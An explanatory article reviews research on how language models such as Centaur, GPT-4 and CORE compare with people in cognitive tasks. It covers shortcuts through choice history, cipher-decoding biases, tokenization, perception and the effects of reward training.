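The preprint *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such links between successive choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text contained no task. When the researchers removed the choice history instead, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models in some tasks.

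Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text given to Centaur in three ways on the four tasks where it had fitted people best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the keys people pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the keys were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

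The test with only the keys is the most convincing. The instruction to output J is harder to interpret because the transcript then shows a person pressing other keys, and a model predicting that person's choices should ignore the instruction after a few trials. Only the first few choices could show whether Centaur follows it. Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of the three conditions, so it does use information about the task.

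In a related check published with the original study, Centaur's developers had it predict each choice in two experiments, one on gambles and one on delayed rewards, without seeing the earlier ones. It did about as well as the cognitive models, which it had clearly beaten when given the full history. The history therefore seems to explain Centaur's lead in those experiments but not all of its success. People's habits are part of their behavior, but they reveal little about how people solve the task in front of them.

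### Simulating an experiment

To simulate a participant, researchers feed the model's own choices back into the text in place of a person's. This is a harder test than predicting a person's next choice. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swap after 50 rounds. A person will switch machines some time after the swap. A program that usually repeats the last key pressed will mispredict that switch but get most of the other rounds right. When the program plays by itself, it won't respond to the swap at all.

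Namazova and colleagues ran this task with Centaur. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but those choices came from a simple learning program, so this part of the study doesn't measure how well Centaur predicts people. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted to the swap less clearly than Llama did. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, which is unlike normal human behavior.

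Namazova and colleagues also used the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. With six, people explore more, because they can still use what they learn. The team found no such effect in Centaur's simulated choices. The original study had reported success on the same task, with an average reward of 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people, and a similar tendency to explore uncertain options. But a player can earn a human-like average reward without exploring more when more choices remain, so matching that average is a less demanding test.

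The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule keeps changing, was not in Centaur's training data. Centaur made many more errors on it than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

### Missing human limits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur outside the range of its training. According to a news report quoted in the blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of 1 millisecond.

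The digits are better evidence than the reaction time, because Centaur was trained on choices and any time it writes is only text. The digits stay in the model's prompt, so it doesn't need anything like human short-term memory. If Centaur matched people's choices because it shared their memory limits, those limits should have appeared with the digits too.

Bowers and his co-authors add in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that even a model that passed such tests might explain nothing. One reason, given by Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) in *Not Even Wrong*, is that a theory should rule some results out. A theory of memory, for example, should rule out people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur's method could fit that result as easily as the real one if given data showing it.

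Binz and colleagues had answered the charge that Centaur would predict any behavior equally well. In a study where people predicted other players' moves in simple games, Centaur was right about human players 64% of the time but about artificial ones only 35% of the time. People had shown a similar gap. This result describes the finished model, so it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues, who are asking what the method could have learned from different data.

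Orr and colleagues also note that nobody had tested people on the text version of the experiments. Participants in a reaction task may have seen shapes flash on a screen, whereas Centaur reads a description of them. If people responded differently to the text, Centaur would be matching human behavior on a different task from the one it was given.

### Similar scores from other models

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tests whether Centaur's score on the two-step task is unusual. It compares 300 human decisions with the choices of five general-purpose models that were given a file describing the rewards in each round. The models scored between 0.54 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 0.58 (DeepSeek-R1), where lower is better. These scores are close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the cognitive model's 0.61.

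But the file showed which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, which participants couldn't know. Without that information, the scores of the two models retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can get a score similar to Centaur's by using information people never had, not that ordinary models predict people as well as Centaur does. This is a good reason not to infer from the score that a model and people share a process. The scores also aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers estimated the ordinary models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, while Centaur's came directly from the model.

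A second experiment has a similar weakness. The models wrote down predicted activity for 14 brain regions, and the predicted pattern across regions correlated with human scans at 0.86 to 0.93. The instructions included an example of such a pattern, so the models may largely have copied it. The authors acknowledge this possibility and don't treat the figures as comparable with Centaur's peak correlation of about 0.37.

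They also scored Centaur against four features of human learning in this task. They credited it with keeping information available between steps, but not with updating its estimates after each reward, planning through the likely routes, or having a limited memory. Centaur's lack of a memory limit fits Bowers's result. Their verdict on planning is less certain because they based it on Centaur's general design without examining what happens inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku has no built-in component for finding state capitals in two steps either, yet tracing showed that it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

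### Later models

Binz and colleagues also used Psych-201 to compare language models more broadly. They found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, predict people's responses better than versions trained further to follow instructions or reason. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. The differences were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference. Most studies of human-like problem solving test the further-trained versions, so they may understate how much base models have learned about human behavior.

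Two of Centaur's developers have since built CORE, a model that addresses several of the criticisms (Binz and Schulz, 2026, *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*). They assembled it from established ideas in psychology, and it has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur. Each layer has a memory that fades over time and stores prediction errors, the differences between the layer's predictions and the values it receives. In a simplified case, a layer that predicts 0.6, receives 1 and has a learning rate of 0.5 adds half the error, or 0.2, to its memory. The current context determines the learning rate and how fast the memory fades.

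Binz and Schulz trained CORE on 7 million choices from 137 experiments. It predicted new sessions better than Centaur did in 47 of 62 studies. That comparison may be unfair because Centaur was originally trained only on the experiments in Psych-101. But CORE also outperformed a standard network with a matched configuration in all 62 studies, which suggests its design helps.

They also simulated whole experiments and checked for the effects that the original studies reported. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects, including all 11 on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgment, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. This is a much broader test of simulation than Centaur's original three tasks. However, an effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction, whatever its size. CORE had also trained on data from the same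 experiments.

CORE's internal quantities are easier to relate to psychological theories than Centaur's. In one layer, for example, most learning rates fell as evidence accumulated, which theories of rational learning predict. This makes it easier to test whether CORE and people use the same process, but it doesn't show that they do. In one experiment, people learning two sorting rules did better when they practiced one rule at a time than when the two were mixed. CORE did not reproduce that advantage, so at least in this case it doesn't seem to learn as people do.

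## Why models and people use different strategies

Training on human choices made Centaur better at predicting people, so what a model learns from affects how closely it resembles them. Researchers have proposed four main reasons why ordinary models differ from people: models learn by predicting text, they receive problems in a different form, they have different limits, and developers later reward them for correct answers. The evidence is strongest for the first two, because researchers could test them by changing one thing at a time. They have tested the effect of limits mostly on reading, and the effect of rewards mostly through models' predictions of what people will do.

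### Training to predict text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that the problem a system adapted to solve affects how it does other tasks. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. Language models adapted to autoregression, or predicting the next word from the words before it, so they should do better when a task is common on the internet and when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even if a fixed procedure gives the answer.

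A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" These ciphers make a good test because decoding works the same way for every shift, but some shifts are much more common than others. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. Explanations of ciphers tend to use a shift of 1, the simplest, or 3, which Julius Caesar used. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2.

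In 2023, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences in which each letter had been shifted one place along the alphabet and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with any other shift. A person who can move letters back by one place and by three can presumably also move them back by two.

GPT-4's accuracy in decoding shift ciphers depended on the sentence being decoded as well as the shift. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its wrong answers could be fluent. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", written with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

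McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right is how well the coded text fits a proposed answer, and the second is how common that answer is as text. When decoding one sentence, GPT-4 turned the invented name "Annathon" into "Annabeth". Suppose its imperfect knowledge of the cipher made the coded letters nine times as probable for Annathon as for Annabeth, but Annabeth was 100 times as common in text. Annabeth would then be favored by 100 to 9. A model that knew the cipher perfectly would rule out Annabeth, however common the name. This is an analysis at Marr's computational level, which means it describes the problem that models are trained to solve. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models carry out the calculation.

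Two other explanations, difficulty and tokenization, fit the results less well. Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2, since a shift of 2 takes less counting. Tokenization could hide the letters inside a word, but GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens. A sorting task also supports the explanation based on frequency. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. With numbers, where web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%.

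GPT-4 answered these questions without writing out any steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) extended the cipher test to models that did write them out, and the probability of the answer still affected their accuracy. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) then tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

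How common a task was had much less effect on o1-preview. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. But it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. When every word in a list began with "i", which made sorting harder, it again sorted more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse.

More recent results suggest that rare shifts are no longer a serious obstacle for reasoning models. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested all 25 shifts with a short instruction to decode the word. OpenAI's o3-mini got 98% right at high effort, against 80% for GPT-4o and 44% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But every answer was a likely string of letters, so the test can't show whether unlikely answers still cause trouble.

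A newer model still showed a bias toward common text on a harder task. In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 had to decipher text without knowing the cipher or the language. It consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. An English-speaking person might well make the same guess. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a cleaner test for such preferences, in which a model is shown random letters and asked which shift produced them. Every shift fits random letters equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

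Familiar content can help models in the same way as familiar tasks. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces familiar names in a reasoning task with invented ones, without otherwise changing the task, and models do worse with the invented names.

These experiments show that text frequency affects which problems models get right. They are weaker evidence that models differ from people, who also guess words from context and may decode an ordinary sentence faster than a scrambled one. Testing people on the same coded sentences would show how much of the effect is specific to models.

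### The form of the input

A person sees 578 as three digits. Llama 3 has a single token for it, while Qwen 2 has one token per digit. A model that produces the whole number as one token must work out all three digits together, but a model that produces one digit at a time can work out the later digits in later steps.

Ordinary models use the same tokens for reading and writing, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated them by training small networks from scratch on three-digit addition. They wrote every number backward, with the units first, so that no digit of the answer depended on a later one. They then tried to read each digit of the answer from the network's internal state just before it began to answer:

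| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Sums right | Digits already worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | 100% | Units only |
| Whole numbers | Separate digits | 98.6% | Units only |
| Separate digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three, the units less clearly |

The form of the answer determined whether the network worked one digit at a time, while the form of the question made little difference. The accuracy figures, which come from the five best versions of each network, are less clear-cut. The two mixed designs were about equally accurate, but networks that answered with whole numbers learned less reliably overall.

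Column addition also works one digit at a time, starting from the units. Changing only how numbers are split into tokens can therefore make the same kind of network add more or less like people are taught to in school. This supports the suspicion that GPT-J and the other models whose arithmetic researchers have traced add as they do partly because they receive a number like 36 as one token.

The evidence from full-sized models is less direct. Baeumel and co-authors had earlier found that models with whole-number tokens develop a separate pathway for each of three digit positions, while models with single-digit tokens develop only one, but those models also differ in other ways. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes experiments in which grouping the digits differently changed both the accuracy of leading models and the kinds of errors they made. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning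 that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, 83 compared models with different number tokens without mentioning the difference.

A model may also fail a visual puzzle because it misreads the pictures. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had a model describe each picture separately, so that no description could give away the rule connecting them. The model then tried to solve the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. GPT-4o's success rate on small ARC-style grids rose from 8% to 20%.

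Researchers also tested whether it mattered which model wrote the descriptions, using puzzles in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weak model, solved 22% of the puzzles without descriptions, 34.5% with descriptions it wrote itself, and 82.5% with descriptions written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself solved 93%. This is good evidence that poor perception, rather than poor reasoning, caused most of LLaVA-1.5's failures on that test.

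The grid puzzles support a weaker conclusion. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o failed four out of five. The researchers traced 39 of its 44 original failures in a sample to misreading the pictures, but they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. If GPT-4o misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading.

Working from text can help models as well as hinder them. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that models did worse on ARC puzzles when the grids were shown as images instead of text, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained an image network only on ARC puzzles, with some further training on the examples in each new puzzle. It solved 60.4% of the original benchmark, close to average human performance. A network can therefore do well on these puzzles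 from images alone, but we can't tell from its score whether it finds the rules a person would.

### Different limits

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human problem solving to limits on time, computation and communication. People have limited time to learn, which favors learners who start with good expectations and need few examples. Each person has only one brain, and this limit on computation favors breaking a problem into parts. Language, teaching and writing are useful because nobody can copy what they know directly into another person's head.

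The Rubik's cube shows how computation affects strategy. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the shortest route in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. People memorize some move sequences and work toward subgoals, such as finishing one side. A solver with enough computation wouldn't need subgoals because it could plan all the way to the end.

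Griffiths concludes that AI should resemble people where it faces the same constraints, such as having to adapt to a new user from very little data. Language models don't share the human limit on learning time. GPT-3 trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud without a break. They don't share the limit on communication either, since developers can copy a trained model exactly.

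Models face limits on computation, since each token passes through a fixed number of layers and longer reasoning uses more resources. But models have not necessarily adapted to these limits. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave leading models six problems at a time, in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one shared budget. The models divided it poorly, even among problems they had already solved when given one at a time. People also run out of time in exams, so this result alone doesn't show that models differ from people. It does show that imposing a budget is not enough to make a model use it well.

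Subgoals complicate the argument. Language models use far more computing power than the General Problem Solver did, yet they split problems into parts more often when reasoning in writing than people do when thinking aloud. One reason may be that models can do only limited computation per token. Another may be that they learned from the writing of people who needed subgoals.

Memory is easier to test, and most of the evidence comes from studies of reading. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) argues that models have become too good at predicting words to explain how people read. A child hears or reads at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore likely to predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers never knew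 the city or have forgotten it.

Models also have better access to what they have just read. When a passage repeats, they can predict the second copy almost perfectly. People can't, and they read the second copy more slowly than they would with perfect memory. People also struggle to work out who ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". Models show no comparable difficulty at "ate", perhaps because they can retrieve several earlier words at once without confusing them.

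If models' memory causes the mismatch, weakening it should make them more like human readers. Oh and Linzen review several experiments that support this. Models' predictions fitted reading times better when researchers made the models attend more to recent words or gave them only the last few words, though Oh and Linzen also cite a conflicting result. Training on less text helped too, but that changes much more than memory. In another study, some training on biology and physics textbooks improved predictions of how experts read such texts, but too much made them worse.

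These are the best experiments on human limits because they change the supposed cause and measure the effect. No experiment of this kind has shown that a weaker memory would make a model do algebra or logic more like a person. That remains plausible, especially since Centaur was trained on human choices and could still recall 256 digits.

### Rewards for correct answers

When developers reward a model for correct answers, any route to the right answer earns the same reward. In a standard form of this training, which penalizes the model for moving too far from where it started, the ideal result is

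new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly the penalty counts. Suppose a model comparing decimals uses place value 50% of the time, pads with zeros 20% of the time, and wrongly picks the longer decimal 30% of the time. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and β is 0.25, the three shares become about 71%, 28% and 1%. The common human mistake almost disappears. The two correct methods stay in the ratio of 5 to 2, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

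This predicts that trained models will lose human errors and human variety, but not that they will abandon human methods. A less human method would become more common only if it succeeded more often or received an extra reward, for instance for being shorter.

Researchers can test the effect by comparing a base model with a further-trained version of it. In the Psych-201 comparison by Binz and colleagues, training models to process images made them slightly worse at predicting people's behavior (by 0.07 standard deviations), and so did training them to follow instructions or to reason. Base models kept improving from one generation to the next, so the widening gap doesn't mean that newer models learn less about people from their training text.

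One possible cause is that later training makes models too certain. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 60% has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.67, while one that gives it 95% scores 1.23, which is much worse. Both models give A the higher probability, so both predict the choices of 60% of people correctly. Excess certainty alone wouldn't lower this kind of accuracy, but Binz and colleagues found that later training did, so the training must also change which responses models rate as most likely.

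Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that the effect of further training depends on the situation. They tested how well 120 pairs of base and further-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It also usually did better when both models received the same prompt, so prompt format can't explain its lead.

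The result reversed in one-shot games and choices between lotteries, where the further-trained models usually did better. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that further training shifts models toward the behavior that standard theory prescribes, which helps when people roughly follow the theory but hurts once they start to retaliate or return favors.

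Both studies measure how well models predict people, not how models solve problems themselves. The logic study by Ozeki and co-authors comes closer to measuring the latter, because it found that reasoning models gave fewer everyday answers than other models developed from the same starting point. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small reward-trained models on problems with made-up rules that contradicted what they knew. Accuracy fell from 75% to 41% in one and from 64% to 36% in the other, as the models relied on memorized facts instead. The models had this problem after reward training, but without results from before it, the study can't show that the training was the cause.

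Further training can make a model's responses more or less like people's, depending on what the model is trained to do. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions gave longer and less varied responses than people. Training them directly on human responses brought both length and variety closer to the human level in all four evaluations. Prompting them, or training them to prefer human responses over their own, had smaller or less consistent effects.

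### What pushes models and people together

Models also learn from millions of textbook solutions, worked examples and forum posts in which people explain how they solved a problem. A model that learns to continue such text may learn the method along with the words. This would explain why models' traces contain so many familiar steps, but there is little direct evidence that the explanations are the cause. Learning to imitate an explanation also doesn't guarantee using the method. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to describe carrying the 1, but it adds in a different way.

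People and a wide range of language models tend to find the same everyday reasoning questions easier. Across 42 open models, Studdiford and Lupyan found that when a model's preference for the right answer was one standard deviation stronger, people's accuracy on that question was about 5 percentage points higher. This could be because people and models learn from some of the same text, or because some questions are hard for any solver.

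Some tasks leave a solver little choice about what to work out. Baeumel and colleagues repeated their addition experiment with numbers in the usual order, so the network had to give the hundreds digit first. That digit may depend on a carry from the tens, although training rewarded only the hundreds digit at that point. In networks that read whole numbers and answered in digits, the researchers could identify the tens digit in advance 69% of the time, up from 12% when the numbers were reversed. In networks that used separate digits throughout, the figure rose from 11% to 29%.

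These networks had never seen a human explanation, so they must have learned to look ahead from the task itself. A person who adds from the left also has to look ahead. But two solvers that need the same information can find it in different ways. A network might estimate the size of the whole sum, while a person checks whether the tens digits add up to more than nine. The Rubik's cube allows even more varied strategies, such as looking up the shortest solution in a table or finishing one side at a time.
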